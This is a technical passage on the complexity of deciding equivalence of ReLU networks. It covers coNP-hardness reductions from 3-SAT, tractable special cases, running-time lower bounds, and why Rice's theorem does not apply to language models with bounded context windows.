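Teuber and colleagues extended the result to pairs of networks in 2021 by reducing from the single-network problem. The reduction starts with any network N and a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, and uses N as the reference network. The second network adds an amount d(x) to N's outputs, where d(x) is at least ε if x meets all the constraints and less than ε if it doesn't. An input is then a counterexample to ε-equivalence exactly when it solves the original problem.

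To build d, let v(x) be the largest amount by which x breaks any constraint. For a constraint of the form "left side ≤ right side", this amount is the left side minus the right side, so v(x) is zero or negative when all the constraints hold. The second network computes

d(x) = ReLU(2ε − ReLU(v(x) + ε)).

If v(x) = 0, the inner ReLU outputs ε and d(x) = ε. If v(x) is negative, the inner ReLU outputs less than ε, so d(x) is larger than ε. If v(x) is positive, the inner ReLU outputs more than ε, so d(x) is smaller than ε, and d(x) reaches zero once v(x) is ε or more.

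A ReLU network can compute v because max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p). It takes the maximum of each pair of constraint values, then of each pair of results, and so on until one value remains. This adds few neurons and only a logarithmic number of layers.

For the formula network with ε = 0.1, the input (1, 1, 1, 0) meets every constraint exactly, so v = 0 and the two networks differ by 0.1. This violates epsilon-equivalence, which requires a difference below ε. At (1, 0, 1, 0), the clause values add up to 2 instead of 3, so v = 1 and the networks give the same output. A tool that could always decide epsilon-equivalence quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

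To show membership in NP, Teuber and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate, which left the same gap as in *Reluplex*. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledged the gap and pointed out that the same repair works here. Under the maximum norm, for example, the certificate lists the phases of both networks, and a linear program for each output finds the largest difference those phases allow. Deciding epsilon-equivalence is therefore coNP-complete.

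### Top-label equivalence and strict inequalities

The same reduction does not work for top-label equivalence, where a counterexample is an input on which the second network scores some other label strictly higher than the reference network's top label. The formula network has output constraints that are equations, such as "the clauses add up to 3". Each equation amounts to two inequalities, "at most 3" and "at least 3", and no input can satisfy both strictly. So v(x) is never below zero for this network, and a second network that changed its label only when v(x) < 0 would never change it.

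Teuber and colleagues therefore first proved that single-network verification remains NP-complete when every constraint is a strict inequality. Their version lets a variable lie slightly away from 0 or 1. It clips each input to the interval from 0 to 1, computes

ε − x + ReLU(2x − 1)

from the clipped value x, and requires the result to lie strictly between 0 and ε. This holds only if x is strictly between 0 and ε or strictly between 1 − ε and 1.

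The clause values are then no longer exactly 0 or 1, but a small enough ε still separates satisfying choices from the others. In a formula with m clauses, a true clause has a value above 1 − ε, so the total is above m(1 − ε) if all are true. A false clause has a value below 3ε, so the total is below m − 1 + 3ε if at least one is false. These ranges don't overlap if ε is less than 1/(m + 3). With three clauses and ε = 0.1, the total is above 2.7 for a satisfying choice and below 2.3 otherwise, so the strict constraint "above 2.7" holds exactly when the choice is satisfying.

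The published proof also requires the total to be less than m, which is a small mistake. If every satisfying choice makes at least two literals true in each clause, every clause equals 1 and the total is exactly m. The argument doesn't need the upper limit, and dropping it repairs the proof.

The single-network problem reduces to comparing two networks. The reference network always scores its first label 2 higher than its second, so it always outputs the first. The second network scores the labels v(x) and −v(x). It outputs the second label exactly when v(x) < 0, that is, when x meets all the strict constraints. A counterexample to top-label equivalence is therefore a solution to the single-network problem.

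We can again use phases to show that top-label non-equivalence is in NP. Once the phases are fixed, the mixed-integer programs for top-label equivalence, one for each ordered pair of labels, become linear programs. If any of them has a positive maximum, the networks disagree on some input. There are polynomially many pairs, so this check takes polynomial time. Together with coNP-hardness, this makes deciding top-label equivalence coNP-complete.

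### Confidence-threshold equivalence

For confidence-threshold equivalence, Teuber and colleagues proved only that the problem is coNP-hard. They kept the second network and changed the reference network so that its first label leads by ln(δ/(1 − δ)). Softmax then gives that label a confidence of exactly δ on every input, so every input meets the threshold and the question is the same as for top-label equivalence. For δ = 0.9, the lead is ln 9, or about 2.197. A network with rational weights can't produce this irrational number, but a slightly larger lead, such as 2.2, also works.

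The membership proof fails because of softmax. Fixing all the phases makes the scores linear in the input, but the condition that the reference network's confidence is at least δ contains a sum of exponentials, which cannot go into a linear program. For a given label and list of phases, the inputs that meet this condition form a convex set, so numerical methods can approximate the maximum very closely. But a proof of membership would have to handle borderline cases exactly.

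The property that VeryDiff checks in practice does not have this problem, because it replaces the confidence condition with a linear one that requires a lead of t over every other label. If t is rational, guessing the phases works as before, and deciding this stricter property is coNP-complete.

### One hidden layer is enough

The networks in these reductions have several layers and sometimes many outputs, so one might hope that simpler networks are easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that a single hidden layer and one output already make the problem NP-hard on the box where every input lies between 0 and 1. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

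f(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ(x)),

where sⱼ(x) is the sum of the literals in clause j. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the hidden layer has 2n + m neurons. The first sum is at most n/2 and reaches that value only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause at such an input. So f reaches n/2 exactly at the satisfying choices. For the example formula, n/2 = 2, and f equals 2 at (1, 1, 1, 0), 1 at (1, 0, 1, 0) and 0 when all inputs are ½.

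Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as open before their work, apparently unaware of this result. But they go further and show that deciding whether such a network's output stays at or below a threshold t is coNP-hard for every t and for every input region that contains some open set, however small.

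Their reduction starts from a problem about graphs. Each edge between two nodes i and j has a whole-number weight wᵢⱼ, which may be negative. The question is whether we can divide the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input for each node and computes

φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

with the sum running over all edges. If we set the inputs in one group to 1 and the rest to 0, φ(x) is the total weight of the edges between the groups.

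No extra component is needed to rule out fractional inputs. As a cut-off rises from the smallest input value to the largest, it divides the nodes at each level into those above and those below, and |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the length of the stretch over which it separates i from j. So φ(x) is the sum of each division's total weight multiplied by the length of the stretch over which that division occurs. If no division has a positive weight, φ cannot be positive at any input, fractional or not.

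Halving all the inputs halves φ(x), so if φ is positive somewhere, it is also positive at points as close to the origin as we like. Biases can move the origin to any point in the region. Restricting a proof to a tiny box around one image therefore does not make the worst case easier. But the construction depends on every neuron switching phase at the centre of the box. In a trained network, shrinking the box usually makes most neurons stable, so small regions are easier in practice.

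### Equivalence with a constant network

These results also apply when the reference network ignores its input. Suppose it always gives two labels the scores (1, 0), so it always chooses the first, while the second network gives them the scores (t, f(x)), where f has one hidden layer. If ties count as agreement, the networks agree exactly when f(x) ≤ t. Deciding top-label equivalence on the region therefore means deciding whether f(x) ≤ t throughout it, which is the problem from Froese and colleagues, so it is coNP-hard.

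Epsilon-equivalence with a constant c requires f to stay strictly between c − ε and c + ε, so it also bounds the output from below. The problem is still hard, because Sälzer and Lange's function f never falls below −m and, if each clause contains three different variables, its maximum is either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1.

Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable, and let x be any input in the box. Rounding each coordinate of x to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes some clause false, so each literal in that clause has value at most ½ at x. If those values add up to s, the first sum in f is at most n/2 − s, and the clause subtracts at least 1 − s. So f(x) is at most n/2 − 1, which gives the gap.

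We choose c and ε so that the upper limit falls in the gap and the lower limit lies below −m. For n = 4 and m = 3, setting c = −1 and ε = 2.5 allows outputs between −3.5 and 1.5. The example formula is satisfiable, so f reaches 2 and the networks are not epsilon-equivalent. In general, c = (n/2 − m − 1)/2 and ε = (n/2 + m)/2 make the networks epsilon-equivalent exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The hardness does not depend on ε being large, because dividing both networks' outputs by 50 would reduce a tolerance of 2.5 to 0.05.

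Exact equality can be much easier to check than agreement within a tolerance. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for whether a network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases outputs zero for every input.

### What worst-case hardness means

If an algorithm could decide in polynomial time whether any two ReLU networks are equivalent, P would equal NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that, but the question is still open. The theorems therefore make a fast general method unlikely but do not rule it out.

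The hardness results also don't determine how hard it is to check a particular pair of networks. Two identical copies of a network are an instance of the same coNP-complete problem, yet ReluDiff settled such an instance in less than a second. In single-network verification, an ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ phase combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but Katz and colleagues' solver proved one property for 41 of these networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total, or some 37,000 per network. That still took about 110 hours, and the solver timed out on four other networks.

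Nobody has shown that training avoids hard cases, although the networks in the hardness proofs are built to encode logical formulas and trained networks are not. Sälzer and Lange proved that single-network verification is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1, so quantizing a network to those three values would not remove the worst case.

The theorems allow fast tools that sometimes return "unknown". A single pass of differential bounds, for example, takes polynomial time and never certifies a false claim. But unless P equals NP, any sound polynomial-time tool must fail to certify some true claims, because a tool that certified all of them would decide every case in polynomial time. Better bounds can reduce these failures on the networks engineers care about, but cannot eliminate them for all networks.

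Every false claim of epsilon-equivalence or top-label equivalence has a short refutation, an input on which the networks disagree. A true claim may have no short proof. The obvious proof requires solving one linear program for each phase combination. Many true claims have much shorter proofs, but if every true claim had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP equals coNP, but no one has disproved it.

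A short refutation may still be hard to find. Random testing would probably miss the spike one millionth wide, although anyone who knows where it is can show that the networks disagree by running each of them once. A solver that reads the weights would find this spike easily, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant differences between two networks that no efficient test will detect.

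## Which restrictions make the problem easier, and what is known about running time

The hardness proofs rely on networks that can have any number of inputs, layers and neurons. Limiting these numbers sometimes makes equivalence decidable in polynomial time. The table separates exact equality, where both networks give the same outputs throughout the region, from looser kinds of agreement, because one restriction helps only with exact equality.

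| Restriction | Exact equality | Epsilon-equivalence or top-label equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| No nonlinear activations | polynomial | polynomial |
| One hidden ReLU layer | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Two hidden ReLU layers | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Fixed number of inputs and of hidden layers | polynomial | polynomial |
| One input, four neurons per layer, any depth | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
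| Every number stored in a few bits | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

### Networks without activations

Without activation functions, each layer computes a function of the form Ax + b, and so does the whole network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that verification questions about such a network are linear programs. The difference between two of these networks also has the form Ax + b, so checking epsilon-equivalence takes two linear programs per output, and checking top-label equivalence takes one for each ordered pair of labels.

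Checking equivalence is almost as easy for ReLU networks if few of their neurons are unstable on the region. With ten unstable neurons across the two networks, there are at most 1,024 phase combinations to check.

These results assume that we know the weights exactly. If each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval, the unknown weights of successive layers are multiplied together. The same paper shows that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even without activation functions and however small the intervals are.

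### Reordering and rescaling neurons

We can recognise some equal networks from their weights alone. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, and so does rescaling a neuron by a positive number c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Take the two networks

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3ReLU(x + 1)
g(x) = 1.5ReLU(2x + 2) + 4ReLU(0.5x − 0.25).

If we rescale each neuron so that x has weight 1 inside the ReLU, f becomes 2ReLU(x − 0.5) + 3ReLU(x + 1), and g becomes the same two terms in the opposite order.

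With more inputs, we can rescale each neuron so that its largest incoming weight has size 1, then sort the neurons and merge any duplicates. In a deep network, we do this one layer at a time. This takes polynomial time, and if the two resulting networks match, that proves the originals are equal on every input, since each step preserves the function.

Failing to match two networks' neurons by reordering and rescaling doesn't prove that the networks compute different functions. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 both equal x, but the neurons switch at 0 in the first network and at −1 in the second. Reordering and rescaling neurons doesn't change where they switch.

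For networks with one hidden layer, we can use a different standard form to decide equivalence. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, such a network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a multiple of |z| for each neuron. We add up the multiples for neurons that switch at the same place. In the example, the absolute values cancel in both networks and only x remains. Any absolute value that does not cancel puts a bend in the function that the other terms cannot remove, because they bend elsewhere. Two networks are therefore equal exactly when their standard forms match. If the inputs are restricted to a box, neurons that never switch inside it count as linear.

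This method fails for agreement within a tolerance, because the bends no longer have to match. It also fails for exact equality once there is a second hidden layer. Let h be Sälzer and Lange's network with one hidden layer from the previous section. If each clause contains three different variables, the maximum of h on the box is n/2 for a satisfiable formula and at most n/2 − 1 otherwise. The network

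ReLU(h(x) − n/2 + ½)

is therefore zero throughout the box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can give all equal networks with two hidden layers the same standard form and all unequal ones different forms.

Similar results exist for tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function. *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (Sussmann, 1992) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, these sign flips and reordering the neurons are the only weight changes that preserve the function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm that removes redundant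 neurons and puts the rest in a standard form.

*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) constructs, for every deep ReLU architecture whose layers never get wider, a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. In other networks with the same architecture, the weights can sometimes change in other ways without changing the function. For example, a neuron that never switches on can have any outgoing weights.

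### Few inputs

A network with few inputs has far fewer linear pieces than phase patterns. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches phase along a line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 100 neurons, that is at most 5,051 pieces, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ phase patterns. With d inputs, the maximum grows like nᵈ. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are linear, so those neurons divide the piece along flat boundaries too, which multiplies the count by at most about nᵈ. A network with L hidden layers of n neurons therefore has at most on the order of nᴸᵈ pieces.

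Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, list the pieces in this way and solve linear programs on each. Their algorithm verifies a single network, but it can compare two if we give it their product network, which has twice as many neurons per layer. Checking equivalence therefore takes polynomial time if d and L are fixed. The polynomial can still be enormous. For two ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this way of counting gives an upper bound of about 2.5 × 10⁴⁷ pieces.

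Listing the pieces is practical for some smaller networks. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this to prove that control systems are stable. One of its networks, with two inputs and eight hidden neurons, divides the region into 16 pieces, where the maximum possible is 37. The program processes pieces in parallel and lists them over 150 times faster than competing tools. The paper does not compare networks, but an equivalence checker could use the same kind of list.

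The running time grows quickly with d because the network's size is raised to a power that depends on d. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, each additional input can multiply the number of pieces by several hundred. An algorithm would scale much better if d affected only a separate factor, as in a running time of 2ᵈ times a fixed power of the network's size. Problems with an algorithm of this kind are called fixed-parameter tractable.

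Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. They start from a graph in which each node has one of k colours and ask whether it contains a clique (a set of nodes in which every two are joined by an edge) with one node of each colour. Their network has only k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of each input represents the node chosen for that colour.

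Each node gets a number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2 and the blue nodes 4 and 8, two inputs that add up to 9 must represent nodes 1 and 8. A single hidden layer can therefore check for each edge using the sum of two inputs. The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't.

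Comparing this network with a constant one, as in the previous section, turns the clique problem into an equivalence problem. If equivalence were fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, finding a clique would be fixed-parameter tractable in the clique's size, which most complexity theorists doubt. Each extra hidden layer moves verification up a level in a hierarchy of complexity classes, which researchers believe get harder at each level.

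Some other questions about ReLU networks are easier in this respect. Deciding whether a single ReLU layer always maps different inputs to different outputs is also coNP-complete in general, but Froese and colleagues (2024) give an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the input dimension.

### One input and many layers

A deep network can have a huge number of linear pieces even with only one input. Two neurons can compute 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function L times gives 2ᴸ pieces, so 30 layers with two neurons each produce about a billion.

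*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proved that verifying a single network is NP-complete even if the network has only one input, between 0 and 1, and four neurons per hidden layer. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the function never changes direction and has few pieces. The cases of two and three neurons per layer are open.

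Earlier reductions from 3-SAT gave each variable its own input, but here a single number has to encode them all. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The choice (true, false, true) becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between ½ and ¾, where the part of the network that extracts the first digit can change its output gradually. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and a ReLU network's output cannot jump. Another part of the network, two neurons wide, outputs zero only near the 2ⁿ valid codes, which rules out all other inputs.

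Deciding whether a network's output satisfies a condition for every input is coNP-complete at the same width. Deciding whether a narrow network is equivalent to a constant one is therefore also coNP-complete.

### Random changes to the weights

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that small random changes to the carefully chosen weights in these proofs would not make the networks easy to verify. For example, the maximum of Sälzer and Lange's network h is at least 1 higher for satisfiable formulas than for unsatisfiable ones. If the random changes alter h's output by less than ½ everywhere in the box, the maximum still distinguishes the two cases, so a fast algorithm for the altered networks would solve 3-SAT.

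### Numbers with few bits

If every number has a fixed number of bits, a network has finitely many possible inputs. Five inputs of 8 bits each allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 10¹², which a computer could check one by one for a small network. An image of 784 pixels allows far too many combinations to check this way.

Deciding equivalence for such networks is still coNP-complete. It is in coNP because the input bits of a counterexample are a short certificate. The hardness proof is simpler than for real numbers because we can limit the inputs to 0 and 1, so the proof doesn't have to rule out fractional inputs. The clause neurons from the previous section then output exactly 0 or 1, and further ReLUs can combine these outputs two at a time. The sums stay between −2 and 2, so three bits per number are enough.

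Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that verifying quantized networks exactly can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, including those in NP and coNP. Their theorem is about a single network and conditions written as formulas about bits, where the number of bits per variable is written in binary. Specifying a million-bit variable takes only 20 binary digits, so a counterexample may be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. This cannot happen when two networks use a fixed format such as 8 bits, so the theorem does not apply to comparing them.

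### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

coNP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but leaves open how slow the best algorithm must be. For sharper claims, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables in the worst case.

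OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input, and the result has a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times 2 to the power of

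O(n log log n / √(log n)).

This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c > 0.

The proofs of coNP-completeness don't use ETH, so they remain valid, but some lower bounds on running time relied on it and are no longer supported. In 2025, Froese and colleagues concluded from ETH that listing all linear pieces is essentially the best possible method, because the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d. This may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

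Assumptions weaker than ETH can recover much of the lost lower bounds. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis from 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithms don't contradict this. Sälzer and Lange's network has 2n + m neurons for n variables and m clauses, so Brunner and colleagues' theorem about reductions applies to it. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm decides top-label equivalence for all pairs of networks with N neurons in 2^(N^0.99) steps. ETH would have given a stronger bound, excluding every exponent that grows more slowly than N.

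Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes another replacement assumption, which Stefan Szeider proposed: a particular clique problem on a square grid has no algorithm substantially faster than trying every choice. Under this assumption, finding a clique of size k among n nodes must take time n raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. The network built from the clique problem has k inputs, so the assumption would also restore Froese and colleagues' claim about listing linear pieces.

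A faster 3-SAT algorithm does not necessarily give an equally fast way to compare networks, because translating the networks into a formula can greatly increase the number of variables. Fortnow gives the travelling salesman problem as an example where this increase cancels the gain. A pair of ACAS Xu networks has 600 ReLUs but 26,000 weights. If the formula needed only 16 new variables per weight, to store a running sum, it would have 416,000 variables. The algorithm would then have to reduce the exponent about 700-fold, from 416,000 to 600, to match trying all 2⁶⁰⁰ phase combinations.

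The translation stays small if every number has a fixed number of bits and every neuron receives a fixed number of inputs. Each neuron then becomes a formula of constant size, so a pair of networks with N neurons in total needs a constant times N variables. For every c > 0, the new algorithm takes fewer than 2ᶜᴺ steps on such pairs once N is large enough.

"Large enough" here means far larger than any real network. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility on all formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique in practical SAT solvers.

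## Whether Rice's theorem applies to a network with a bounded context window

coNP-completeness limits how quickly an algorithm can decide equivalence. Several papers on AI safety make a stronger claim. They argue from Rice's theorem that no algorithm, however slow, can verify how an arbitrary AI system behaves. The theorem does cover equivalence of computer programs in general. But it does not cover a language model with a bounded context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can take as input.

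### The theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about programs on an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. Such a program may run forever on some inputs. The theorem states that for every non-trivial property of the functions these programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. A property is non-trivial if some of these functions have it and others don't.

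Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on nothing but which outputs a program gives for which inputs. *Rice's Theorem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives halting within five steps as an example of a property the theorem doesn't cover, since we can run the program for five steps and see. Computing the same function as a fixed program Q is a non-trivial property that depends only on inputs and outputs, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is equivalent to Q.

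The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program a ever stops on a given input i. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. Suppose an algorithm could recognise every program that computes squares. Given a and i, we write a new program t that does the following on input n:

1. Run a on i and ignore the result.
2. Return n².

If a halts on i, then t computes squares. If a runs forever, t never reaches the second step and returns nothing for any n. By deciding whether t computes squares, the algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For another property, we replace n² with a function that has the property. This works if the function that never returns anything lacks the property. If that function has the property, we apply the argument to the property's negation.

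Step 1 needs programs that can run without limit, because *a* may never stop. A network that performs a fixed number of operations can't carry out this step for every *a*.

Equivalence can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Given a program *a* and an input *i*, consider a second program that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i* for *n* steps, and returns 1 if *a* has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always halts. It returns 0 for every *n* if and only if *a* never halts on *i*, so deciding whether it is equivalent to a program that always returns 0 would solve the halting problem. This argument needs arbitrarily large inputs *n*. If every run halts and there are only finitely many inputs, we can decide equivalence by trying them all.

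### Trying every input

A language model with a bounded window meets both conditions. Each call takes a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to a maximum length, and performs a limited amount of arithmetic. To decide whether two such models are equivalent, we can run both on every possible list and compare the outputs. The comparison is exact if every number is stored in a fixed number of bits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to argue that AI systems in general are unverifiable, but it makes the same exception for a network of fixed size that takes L bits as input, because checking all 2ᴸ inputs decides whether its outputs are always acceptable.

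For ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, going through the phase combinations replaces trying every input.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens. It therefore has 50,257¹⁰²⁴ possible full-length inputs, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. Including all the shorter inputs adds only 0.002 percent.

At a million comparisons per second, trying all inputs of two tokens would take 42 minutes. Three tokens would take about four years, and four tokens about 200,000 years. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe tested 10²⁰ inputs per second for 10¹⁸ seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, they would test about 10¹¹⁸ inputs. So although the problem is decidable, deciding it by trying every input is infeasible.

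Decidability is also a property of a class of problems, not of one pair of networks. Any two particular networks either are equivalent or are not, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer for that pair, even if nobody knows which. The equivalence of two particular networks therefore can't be undecidable. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides, for every program, whether it computes squares, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program does.

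### Writing the length limit in unary or binary

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard such questions are for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in the input. The researchers asked whether a given encoder that accepts or rejects lists of tokens accepts any list at all. When the list can be any length, this question is undecidable for some classes of encoders.

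With a limit of n tokens, the question is decidable for any encoders whose outputs a computer can calculate. For sufficiently expressive encoders, it is NP-complete if n is written in unary, as a row of n marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially longer than the problem statement, and checking them may take exponential time.

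In both cases, the certificate is a list that the encoder accepts, and we can check it by running the encoder once. The cases differ in the length of the problem statement, as with the bit widths written in binary in the previous section. A limit of 1,024 takes 1,024 marks in unary but only 11 digits in binary.

The hardness proof uses the problem of deciding whether tiles can fill a triangle, given rules about which tiles may be adjacent and which come first and last. The encoder receives a tiling as a list, row by row. It computes each tile's row and column, then uses attention to compare the tile with its neighbours in the same row and the next. It accepts exactly the correct tilings. The proof relies on hardmax attention, which uses only the positions with the highest score. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their hardness results also hold for softmax attention, which is more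 common in practice.

As with ReLU networks, these results extend to equivalence by comparing an encoder with one that rejects everything. For the same classes of encoders, deciding equivalence up to length n is therefore coNP-complete when n is written in unary and coNEXPTIME-complete when n is written in binary.

Unary is the more natural measure for a model like GPT-2, which stores a separate list of numbers for each of its 1,024 positions, so its description is already longer than its window. At 16 bits per token, a counterexample to the equivalence of two such models fits in two kilobytes, although finding it may be infeasible. The binary measure is relevant if a model calculates its position values from a formula, because its window could then be exponentially longer than its description. The problem is then hard even if P equals NP, because NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have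 no polynomial-time algorithm.

### Finite versions of Rice's theorem

Boolean circuits are a finite counterpart of programs. A circuit computes a yes-or-no function of n bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. It always halts and has only 2ⁿ possible inputs, so every property of its function is decidable. A finite version of Rice's theorem therefore has to be about how long it takes to decide a property. Results about circuits also apply to ReLU networks with inputs of 0 and 1, because 1 − a computes "not a" and ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b".

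Some non-trivial properties of circuits are easy to decide. For example, we can run a circuit once to find out whether it outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. We can also easily check whether two language models give the same answer to one particular prompt.

In *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, Borchert and Stephan (1996) therefore studied properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. They proved that every such non-trivial property is UP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would also give a fast algorithm for every NP problem whose "yes" answers each have exactly one certificate.

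Equivalence can be stated as a property of the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Given two circuits, we can build a third that outputs 1 exactly where their outputs differ, so the two are equivalent when the third outputs 1 on no inputs. Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, note that such a property is coNP-hard whenever it allows only a finite, non-empty set of counts. Equivalence allows only the count 0, so it is coNP-hard. Allowing up to ten disagreements also gives a finite set, so this weaker requirement is no easier to check in the worst case.

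Some properties, such as disagreeing on an even number of inputs, allow infinitely many counts and exclude infinitely many others. For these, Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended the earlier result from problems with exactly one certificate per "yes" answer to problems with at most a fixed number of certificates.

### Reading the weights and querying the network

People sometimes take Rice's theorem to mean that the only useful thing we can do with a program is run it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) conjectured a "scaled-down Rice's theorem" for circuits: if a fast algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's function by reading the circuit, then a fast algorithm can also decide it using only queries to the circuit and a limit on its size.

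Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) explain in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* why a proof of this conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ. Someone who can only query a circuit with n input bits needs about 2ⁿ queries to find out whether it ever outputs 1, because it may do so for only one input. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can answer this question by reading the circuit either. But if P equalled NP, such an algorithm would exist.

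Barak and colleagues showed that a broader version of the conjecture is false if one-way functions exist. This version includes problems where the algorithm needs to be right only on circuits from a particular collection. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

The counterexample gives one program's code to another as input. Program C returns β on input α and 0 on every other input, where α and β are long secret numbers. Program D takes a program's code as input and returns 1 if that program returns β on α. Anyone who has code for C, however scrambled, can give it to D and get 1. Someone who can only query C and D has no code for C to enter, so unless they guess α, they can't distinguish C from a program that always returns 0.

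A circuit has inputs of fixed size, and C's code may be too long to fit into D, so the full construction uses encryption to evaluate C's code one gate at a time. A fast algorithm can then recover the original circuit from any equivalent one. No fast algorithm with only query access can predict a certain bit of the original circuit noticeably better than by guessing.

Some ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers also have this property, if factoring certain large numbers is hard. Under that assumption, Barak and colleagues build their circuits from a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which output 1 when a sum s reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise. When s and t are whole numbers, ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) gives the same output. So someone who has a network's weights can in principle learn facts about its behaviour that they couldn't learn from any feasible number of queries.

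Two identical copies of GPT-2 are a simpler example. We can prove they are equivalent by comparing their files. Someone who could only query them, and knew nothing else about them, would have to try all 10⁴⁸¹⁴ inputs to prove it.

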